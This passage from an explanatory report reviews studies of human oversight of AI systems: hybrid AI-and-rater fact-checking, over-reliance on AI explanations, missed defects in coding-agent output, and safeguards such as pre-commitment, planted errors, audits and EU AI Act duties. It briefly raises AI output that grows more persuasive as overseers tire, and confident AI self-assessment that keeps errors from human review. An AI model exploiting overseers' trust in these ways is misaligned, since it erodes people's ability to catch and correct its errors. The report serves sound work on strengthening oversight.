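Jain and colleagues tried to use people only where they would add the most. Their test set contained 1,918 sentences from real answers by Gemini, Google's language model. Raters trained in fact-checking had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The researchers built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the checker was closely related to the model that had written the sentences.

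The fact-checker broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave the sentence a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict among the rest. The fact-checker's confidence was the share of those runs that agreed with that verdict.

The AI's verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, while individual online raters working without help were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote of several raters was right 80.6% of the time according to the paper's main text, or 84.7% according to its appendix, both below the AI's figure.

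The AI was much less reliable when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore used hybridization, accepting the raters' verdict on these 280 sentences and the AI's on the other 1,638. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

In a later round, raters also saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

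| Who rated the sentences | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unassisted people rating the uncertain cases | 89.3% |
| AI, with people who saw its evidence rating the uncertain cases | 91.3% |

This is the best result in this group of experiments, and people and AI together clearly beat either alone. It is less clear that the last two points of improvement came from the evidence people were shown. The people who saw it took part later, and many could have practised in earlier rounds. In an even later round, unassisted people brought overall accuracy to 90.3%, so practice alone may explain part of the gain. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which could make hybridization look slightly better than it would on new sentences.

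Hybridization does not correct the errors an AI makes confidently. The percentages imply that the fact-checker made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences that no person rated under this arrangement. Those 125 made up about three-quarters of the mistakes remaining in the version that reached 91.3%, and better assistance could not have helped people catch them.

An AI's confidence could be a particularly poor guide when the AI compares its own work with a person's. If it confidently preferred its own output even where the person's was better, a system that sent people only uncertain cases would never send them those comparisons.

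### Which kinds of help misled people

To find out which parts of the fact-checker's output were useful, Jain and colleagues ran ten versions of the rating task at the same time, with different people in each. One group had no help. In the debate version, people saw one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. On the 280 uncertain sentences, the researchers compared each assisted group with the unassisted one:

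| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Search results and quoted evidence | More accurate | No clear effect |
| Debate between two AI arguments | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Verdict only | More accurate | No clear effect |
| Verdict and confidence score | More accurate | Less accurate |
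| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence score | More accurate | Less accurate |

Showing people the evidence, reasoning and verdict together had the strongest effects. They gave the right rating 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong, their odds of doing so were roughly half what they were without help. These effects nearly cancelled out, so average accuracy barely changed, which could make it look as if people were ignoring the AI.

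This is over-reliance, and it occurred despite several warnings that the AI could be wrong. The confidence scores did not prevent it either, although they were low on these sentences and matched the AI's real accuracy fairly well.

Search results and quotations together did better. When the AI was right, they raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, people were 64.0% accurate with this help and 61.5% accurate without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Doing no detectable harm is an achievement, but even this help did not clearly make people better at catching the AI's errors, and it mainly improved their accuracy when the AI was already right.

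The comparison combines cases where the fact-checker approves a false sentence with cases where it rejects a true one. A rater who agrees lets one of Gemini's errors through in the first case and creates a false alarm in the second. Only the first is a shared error in the sense used here, so the results don't directly measure how many of Gemini's false statements people accepted because of the assistance.

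People seem to have avoided over-relying on the debate version partly because it was unhelpful. They had to read about twice as much text as in the next longest version, and the researchers suspect that some ignored it. The researchers had not trained the fact-checker to argue both sides, so this was a weak test of debate.

### When the raters had more practice

Jain and colleagues later repeated the task with the same pool of raters. Individual raters working without help were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first round, and 74.1% of the time on the uncertain sentences, up from 67.3% in the ten-version experiment.

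The evidence that had helped before no longer made a significant difference. People who saw everything, including the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence score, were less accurate than those without help (70.0% compared with 74.1%). In the earlier experiment, the same display had barely changed average accuracy. As people improved, they had less to gain from the AI's correct verdicts but apparently kept following its wrong ones. The worked example at the start gave a reason to expect this, since a skilled reviewer has more to lose from misleading help.

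According to the appendix, the raters had gained experience from this task and from other teams' fact-checking tasks, but Jain and colleagues do not report how much. Some had probably practised with the assistant and others without it, and the least capable may have dropped out. The raters could therefore have improved by learning from AI help, but the improvement is not evidence that they did. To test coaching, the researchers would have needed to assign some people to practise with the assistant and others to practise alone, then compare their unaided work.

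The result does show that a single trial can't settle whether an assistant helps a workforce. A company that tested the full display on new raters might see no harm, introduce it, and never notice when it later began to hold them back.

### Harder questions and a more capable model

Xu and colleagues tried similar methods on a wider range of tasks, using GPT-5-mini and people recruited online. Hybridization raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%, a difference that was far from statistically significant.

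One reason is that the AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the questions. Even a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have brought accuracy to only about 78%. The percentages also imply that unaided people were right on roughly 60% of the questions the AI got right, but only about 29% of those it got wrong. These people had not seen the AI's answers, so they did worse because the same questions were hard for both, not because the AI's advice misled them.

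The other reason is that GPT-5-mini's confidence poorly predicted when it needed help. On tasks about detecting deception, it distinguished the model's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. People had strengths that could have helped on these tasks. In one set of conversations, they were better at noticing social manipulation, while the AI was better at noticing technical threats. In another, people recognised warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI spotted sabotage hidden in routine operations.

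Xu and colleagues also tested assistance on questions where the model was least confident. People saw its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the 37.7% that GPT-5-mini achieved alone. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right. The 5.3-point gain on questions it got wrong was not statistically significant.

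Xu and colleagues call this pattern over-reliance, but it doesn't meet the definition used here, because people with help did no worse on the questions the AI got wrong. The small improvement on those questions could be real, since a test of only 122 questions is too small to rule it out. But most of the benefit came from people adopting correct answers, which is a different skill from rejecting wrong ones. People also tended to settle on the AI's first suggestion and discount its second, even when the second was right.

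The help seems to have made majority voting less useful. A majority vote was right 35.2% of the time without help, almost seven points more often than individuals, but 38.5% of the time with it, hardly more often than individuals. This would happen if people who saw the same suggestions made the same mistakes. In Jain and colleagues' later round, raters who saw only evidence still gained about nine points from voting. The tasks and the number of votes differed, so this only hints that seeing an AI's answers may lead people to make the same mistakes more than seeing its evidence does.

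### Checking a coding agent

The raters in these experiments judged short answers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied work closer to the oversight of AI agents by asking 36 people to complete six small programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in the other two. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

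People found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they still rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most had made some effort. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond running the required check, such as rereading the instructions or trying an example. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where these efforts failed:

- In 23 cases, people checked only in a general way, for instance by rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code.
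- In 5 cases, they tested for a specific problem, but not the one that was there.
- In 5 cases, they produced a result that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant.
- In 4 cases, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

One program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. A person had to consider what could go wrong with refunds to think of that test, and she had no particular reason to, since the agent presented its code confidently and the code ran.

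After three tasks, people saw how their solutions had performed. They then fixed 51% of hidden defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely than before to make additional checks, but they were better at recognising defects. Their confidence hardly changed. The feedback seems to have helped, although practice may have contributed too.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it could be misleading. If the effect is real, overseers of a reliable system will be less alert most of the time.

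The study does not show that the agent made people worse at finding defects, because no group reviewed the same code without it. The researchers also planted the defects, and some were much harder to find than others. People fixed one 8% of the time and another 75% of the time. An agent's natural mistakes could be easier or harder to find than these.

### Why experts might do better

Most participants in these studies were not experts in what they judged. They had signed up for paid online work, and some may have put in little effort. In the freelancer experiment, at least one participant had someone else do the task.

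Experts can notice an AI's mistakes using knowledge that did not come from the AI. A contract lawyer may recognise a misstated rule at once, while a layperson can only judge whether the explanation sounds right. In the programming study, people who rated themselves beginners fixed 17% of hidden defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Knowledge of programming seems to have mattered more, though the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

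Greater motivation might help less. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. The bonus raised unassisted raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the AI got wrong. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still over-relied on the AI when offered the same bonus. The bonus seems to have made people more careful but no less willing to trust a persuasive explanation.

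Expertise does not remove the problem, since even highly experienced radiologists often accepted wrong advice about mammograms. Experts may also face harder conditions for checking than in these experiments. The freelancers had twenty minutes for each question and knew that the AI was sometimes wrong, and it gave wrong answers to a quarter of the questions. A busy professional may have two minutes to check a system that is wrong once in a thousand cases.

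Online raters are the right people to study for one important use, because AI developers often hire people in much the same way to judge the outputs on which they train their models. The results are a more direct warning about that work than about hospitals or law firms.

Testing experts will also become harder as AI systems improve. To count missed errors, researchers need an answer key they trust more than the AI or the people taking the test. Jain and colleagues could get one from trained fact-checkers. They expect this to get harder as AI raters approach expert level, and think some questions, such as those about moral reasoning, may already lack a good way to establish the right answer.

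## Which arrangements keep an overseer's judgement independent

Ghanem argues that a person's independence from a particular AI system erodes with exposure unless the organisation protects and measures it. Many organisations assume instead that a check is independent of the system because a human carries it out, an assumption Ghanem calls the weakest part of the usual case for human oversight.

Ghanem cites Perry and colleagues, who found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Ghanem attributes this to participants adopting the assistant's assumptions when they read its output. Ghanem also cites Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that even experts became less vigilant when automation was reliably right but recovered when its reliability varied, so the loss of vigilance may be reversible.

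Ghanem's paper reports no new experiment, but it offers a way to test its claim about people. The claim is wrong if reviewers who see the AI's verdict before recording their own judgement share the AI's errors no more often than reviewers who see the verdict afterwards.

The paper also lists seven conditions for a useful human review, each with a sign that an organisation can check:

| Condition | What it requires | How to check |
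|---|---|---|
| Competence | The reviewer can do the task unaided and keeps practising | Share of planted errors she catches without help |
| Time | She has longer than a competent review takes | Typical review time against time available |
| Information | She can see the evidence, its source and the AI's uncertainty | Gaps in the records of decisions |
| Judgement before verdict | She records a view before seeing the AI's | Share of decisions with such a record, and how often the two disagree |
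| Vigilance | She meets varying reliability and planted errors | Catch rate over time, and override rate against the AI's error rate |
| Organisational independence | She is outside the team that builds or runs the AI | Reporting lines and conflicts of interest |
| Power to halt | She has a tested way to stop the system in time | Time taken to stop it in drills |

Some of these signs can show that oversight is failing but not that it is working. If a system is wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer overrides it in 0.5%, she has caught at most a tenth of its errors. If she overrides it in 5% of cases, she may have caught every error, or she may have rejected correct outputs and missed errors.

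Ghanem's ratio, which compares how often a reviewer misses the AI's errors with how often she misses other errors, has a similar limit, because a reviewer who decided by coin toss would score a perfect 1. An organisation needs reviewers who are good at the task as well as independent, and some ways of protecting independence take away help that would have made them better at it.

### Judging before the AI's answer appears

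The most direct way to stop advice from swaying a judgement is to have the overseer judge first. Mitchell and colleagues call this pre-commitment and point out that it also leaves a record for others to analyse.

The best-known evidence comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which tested "cognitive forcing functions", designs that push people to think analytically about an AI's recommendation. People over-relied on the AI significantly less often with these designs than with simple explanations of its recommendations. Ghanem takes this as support for recording a judgement first. But cognitive forcing functions also include designs that delay the AI's output or let people choose whether to see it, so the overall result doesn't isolate the effect of recording a judgement first.

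The designs most helped people high in "need for cognition", meaning those more motivated to think hard. A manager who introduced such a design might therefore see the least improvement in reviewers who were already skimming.

The freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers on law, surgery and Lojban also recorded a guess before seeing each answer, but they still became more confident in its wrong answers. Most of them probably knew too little to have much reason to stick to their guesses. An early judgement is likely to protect an overseer only if she has had the time and knowledge to do more than guess.

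What the organisation does with the record also matters. Suppose a reviewer working alone would object to 70 of 100 wrong answers, but drops half of those objections after reading the AI's arguments. If only her final view counts, 35 objections remain, whereas sending every early disagreement to a second person who has not read the arguments means all 70 answers are checked again.

Pre-commitment does not correct what the overseer has already learned from the system. The intensive-care clinician whose sense of danger has shifted over the years would record her shifted judgement first. The overseer also has to do the whole task before getting any help, which loses much of the time the AI was supposed to save. Ghanem would require pre-commitment where mistakes are serious or hard to undo, for example before anyone merges AI-written code that handles logins or encryption.

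### Showing evidence and leaving out the verdict

Showing an overseer the AI's evidence but not its verdict prevents her from deferring to that verdict. In Jain and colleagues' study, fact-checking raters who saw only the AI's search results and quotations did no detectably worse on the claims it got wrong. The protection is partial because the AI still chooses what the overseer reads. She also gets less help in the many cases where its verdict would have been right.

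Designers can also leave part of the reasoning to the overseer. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments in which people received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions. A person can finish the reasoning herself in both tasks, but she may not be able to for a surgical question or a long contract.

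*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation, and identifies situations in which explanations do reduce over-reliance. If that is right, making a check quicker could also get people to check, as making acceptance slower could. A link to the exact sentence that supports or contradicts a claim would help a busy reviewer more than a link to a forty-page document.

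### Practising without the AI

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. They also want to prevent the larger problem of an organisation where nobody understands the work well enough to oversee it. Practising without AI helps overseers keep their skills, and can expose learned blind spots if the practice cases include the AI's typical mistakes.

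The case for scheduled practice without AI rests mainly on Bainbridge's argument that people keep skills by using them. None of the clinical or programming studies tested it as a remedy, and one gives some reason for doubt. The Polish endoscopists regularly had days without AI, and their detection rate fell on those days. If the software caused this, regular breaks from using it were not enough to prevent the fall.

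Practice may need feedback to be useful. An endoscopist seldom learns right away what she missed, but a radiologist who rereads old scans with known outcomes can see her mistakes the same afternoon. Using old scans also avoids the ethical problem of practising on current patients. Swedish breast screening found more cancers with AI than without it, so radiologists who practised unaided on current patients might miss some of those cancers. One day of practice a month takes about 5% of working time.

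### Planting known errors

Organisations can insert known errors into an AI's output and check whether the overseer catches them. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors "canaries" and suggest that an overseer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands used this method and revealed a failure that approval records alone could not have shown.

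Planted errors may also keep people alert. Parasuraman and Manzey's finding about varying reliability suggests this, as does the programming study in which people fixed more hidden defects right after a visible failure. But neither is a test of whether months of planted errors make overseers better at catching real ones.

Planted errors are useful only to the extent that they resemble the AI's own mistakes. If a manager invents the errors, reviewers may get good at spotting the kinds she thinks of. If she reuses real errors that reviewers have caught, she leaves out the ones that everybody missed, which matter most. The organisation also has to remove every planted error before it does any damage.

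Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of testing is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results in performance reviews. Reviewers would then have a reason to look for the planted errors and neglect everything else. The scores would also be too noisy to judge individuals fairly. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 30% who sees 20 planted errors in a month will miss six on average, but anything from two to ten would be unsurprising. Results pooled over a team or a year are much more informative.

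### Reviewers who never see the AI's help

Using some reviewers who have never worked with the AI is the only one of these arrangements that prevents all three problems. These reviewers can't follow the AI's advice, can't have picked up its blind spots, and haven't lost practice by relying on it. However, the organisation has to pay for a second review, and it will have more trouble finding people who don't use AI tools as the tools spread.

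A reviewer without AI help can add a lot if her mistakes are different, even though such help exists because unaided people are often not good enough. The coached reviewer in the worked example missed 30% of the AI's errors when a third of those errors were shared, and two such reviewers both missed 21.5%. If the second reviewer instead works unassisted and misses 60% of errors, spread evenly over both types, the two will both miss only 18%. She remains a better choice than a second coached reviewer until her miss rate passes about 72%.

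This advantage disappears if the shared errors are also harder for her to catch. If she misses 85% of the shared errors and 47.5% of the others, she still misses 60% overall, but the pair miss about 24%, which is worse than two coached reviewers. Something like this may be common, since unaided people in Xu and colleagues' tests were right on only about 29% of the questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong.

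False alarms are another drawback of unassisted review. If the reviewer rejects a fifth of 900 correct answers, somebody has to sort through 180 mistaken rejections. And where unaided people barely beat chance, as they did on Recchia and colleagues' questions about law, medicine and Lojban, the objection to relying on them is right. The organisation then needs to find reviewers with real expertise or give its current ones a better way to check answers.

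### Help from a differently built system

One possibility is a helper that doesn't share the first system's faults. Ghanem lists six things that two systems may have in common:

- training data
- the earlier models they descend from
- training procedure and vendor
- tools and prompts
- method of checking
- what they check against, such as a written specification

A model bought from another company has a different training procedure and perhaps a different lineage, but the two models have probably still learned from much of the same public data.

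Two experiments that Ghanem cites measured how much variety helps. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had coding agents write 48 versions of the same program. Taking a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Nogueira and colleagues combined programs from five models and got less than half the improvement in reliability they would have seen if the programs had failed independently. Variety helped in both experiments, but these were votes among programs, and a person who hears from two models may not combine their advice as well.

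The conventional program-analysis tools that Ghanem favours differ more from a language model, but each covers only certain faults. A tool that detects unsafe uses of computer memory can't determine whether a program lets the wrong employee read a salary file, since that depends on what the company wants. Ghanem therefore leaves people to decide what the system should do. If the instructions for a billing program never mentioned refunds, a program that didn't handle refunds could pass every check against those instructions.

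A differently built helper makes wrong advice less likely to go unchallenged. But the overseer may still defer to the new helper, and she gets no more practice than before.

### The rest of Mitchell and colleagues' inventory

Mitchell and colleagues collected many more remedies and present two as new proposals. One is to track whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise. The other is to check whether an AI's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseers tire, which could give early warning of the training loop the researchers fear. Neither has been tested yet.

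The other remedies draw on earlier research, though Mitchell and colleagues did not test them on people overseeing AI agents. Managers can watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. They can schedule breaks, drop targets for how much work overseers approve, and make sure nobody approves work she benefits from. The agent can finish a logical unit of work before requesting review, so that the overseer judges related changes together. At important moments, the overseer can be prompted to say what evidence would change her mind.

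Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several remedies, partly because breaks, rotation, separate roles and planted errors keep working even when an overseer's judgement has slipped without her noticing. A prompt to think harder may fail then, because it depends on her paying attention.

### Working through an audit

An organisation can find out whether its AI's assistance makes reviewers miss more of the AI's errors. It would need to take four steps:

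1. Experts who have not seen the assistance thoroughly check a random sample of the AI's outputs to find its errors, including ones that ordinary reviewers overlook.
2. The organisation randomly assigns comparable reviewers to work with or without the assistance.
3. Both groups review the same mixture of the AI's errors, errors from other sources and correct outputs.
4. The auditors compare how many errors of each kind the groups missed and how many correct outputs they rejected.

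Suppose that unassisted reviewers miss 30% of the AI's errors and the organisation wants to know whether assistance raises this to 40%. For an 80% chance of detecting such a rise at the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgements each group must make on the AI's errors is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 350

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for that significance level and that chance of detection. A smaller rise, to 35%, would take nearly 1,400 judgements per group.

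The formula assumes that judgements are independent, which is optimistic when each reviewer makes several. If 35 reviewers per group each judge ten errors, and judgements by the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.1, the number of judgements needed per group nearly doubles to about 670.

Finding the errors may take more work than reviewing them. To find 35 errors, experts have to check about 1,750 outputs if the AI is wrong 2% of the time, and about 35,000 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. The reviewers also need to see plenty of correct outputs, or they will notice the frequent errors and be more careful than they are at work. If one item in twenty contains an AI error, each group has to make 7,000 judgements to get 350 on errors, which takes more than 230 hours at two minutes per judgement.

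An audit might produce results like these:

| Reviewers (invented figures) | AI's own errors missed | Other errors missed | Ghanem's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 30% | 25% | 1.2 |
| Assisted | 40% | 20% | 2.0 |

The unassisted group's ratio of 1.2 suggests that the AI's errors are somewhat harder to find even without assistance. The assistance accounts for the rise to 2.0. It made reviewers better at catching other people's mistakes but worse at catching the AI's, so a test that used only planted errors would have misled the organisation. The improvement is smaller than the decline, however, and confirming it would take about 1,100 judgements per group.

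This comparison measures only the effect of advice on the case at hand. Measuring the effect of coaching would take months of assisted and unassisted work, followed by a test with the assistance switched off. Ghanem recommends repeating the measurement after every change of model and reporting each type of error separately, because a reviewer may be independent of an AI on one type but not another.

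Overseers can't easily run such an audit themselves, because each sees one case at a time. Gaube and colleagues propose a separate layer of "systemic" oversight, in which people look at results across many cases and can redesign the system or the job.

### Slower work and unpopular tools

Most of these arrangements slow people down, so Ghanem proposes using them selectively. Where an action is easy to undo and an independent check exists, the AI can act within limits a person set in advance, and people can review a sample of its actions later. Ghanem predicts that at high volumes this will catch more errors than asking someone to approve every action.

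Nobody has tested that prediction directly, but it is plausible. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 50 of them wrong. A tired reviewer who has to approve each action before it happens, and who catches 5% of the errors, will stop two or three. A reviewer who carefully examines a random 100 actions afterwards will see about five errors, and will find three or four if she catches 70% of them. The errors she finds will already have happened, so the argument applies only to reversible actions.

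People may also dislike being made to think. Buçinca and colleagues found that people tended to perform better with systems they liked and trusted less. A company that chose its oversight tools by user satisfaction could easily end up with those that protect judgement least.

Some of the dislike may come from work that feels pointless. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, which left less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for mistakes the AI was prone to make, or making sure borderline answers were graded fairly. They also wanted to contribute something meaningful and to talk to other overseers.

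Giving people fewer cases and more say over each one would meet some of these wishes without weakening the check. Reviewers can also discuss cases freely once they have recorded their judgements, but if they compare notes earlier, they may come to miss the same things.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act leaves most of these choices open. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. A provider can build them into the product or specify what the organisation using it should do. Overseers must be able to override and stop the system and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly.

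According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation using the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and auditors could use these.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal. The fact-checking raters who over-relied on the AI had received several warnings that it could be wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Neither article requires anyone to record a judgement first, practise unaided or count the errors that overseers miss.

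Even when two people must separately verify a biometric match, their judgement may not be independent of the system, because both may know its answer before they look. EU or national law can also waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reports that Annex III covers uses such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, and that its rules were originally due to apply in August 2026.

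Lawmakers postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. Companies that follow these standards can presume they comply with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, lists only the quality management standard as published and the rest as in development. The people drafting the others could still ask providers to measure how often overseers miss a system's errors.
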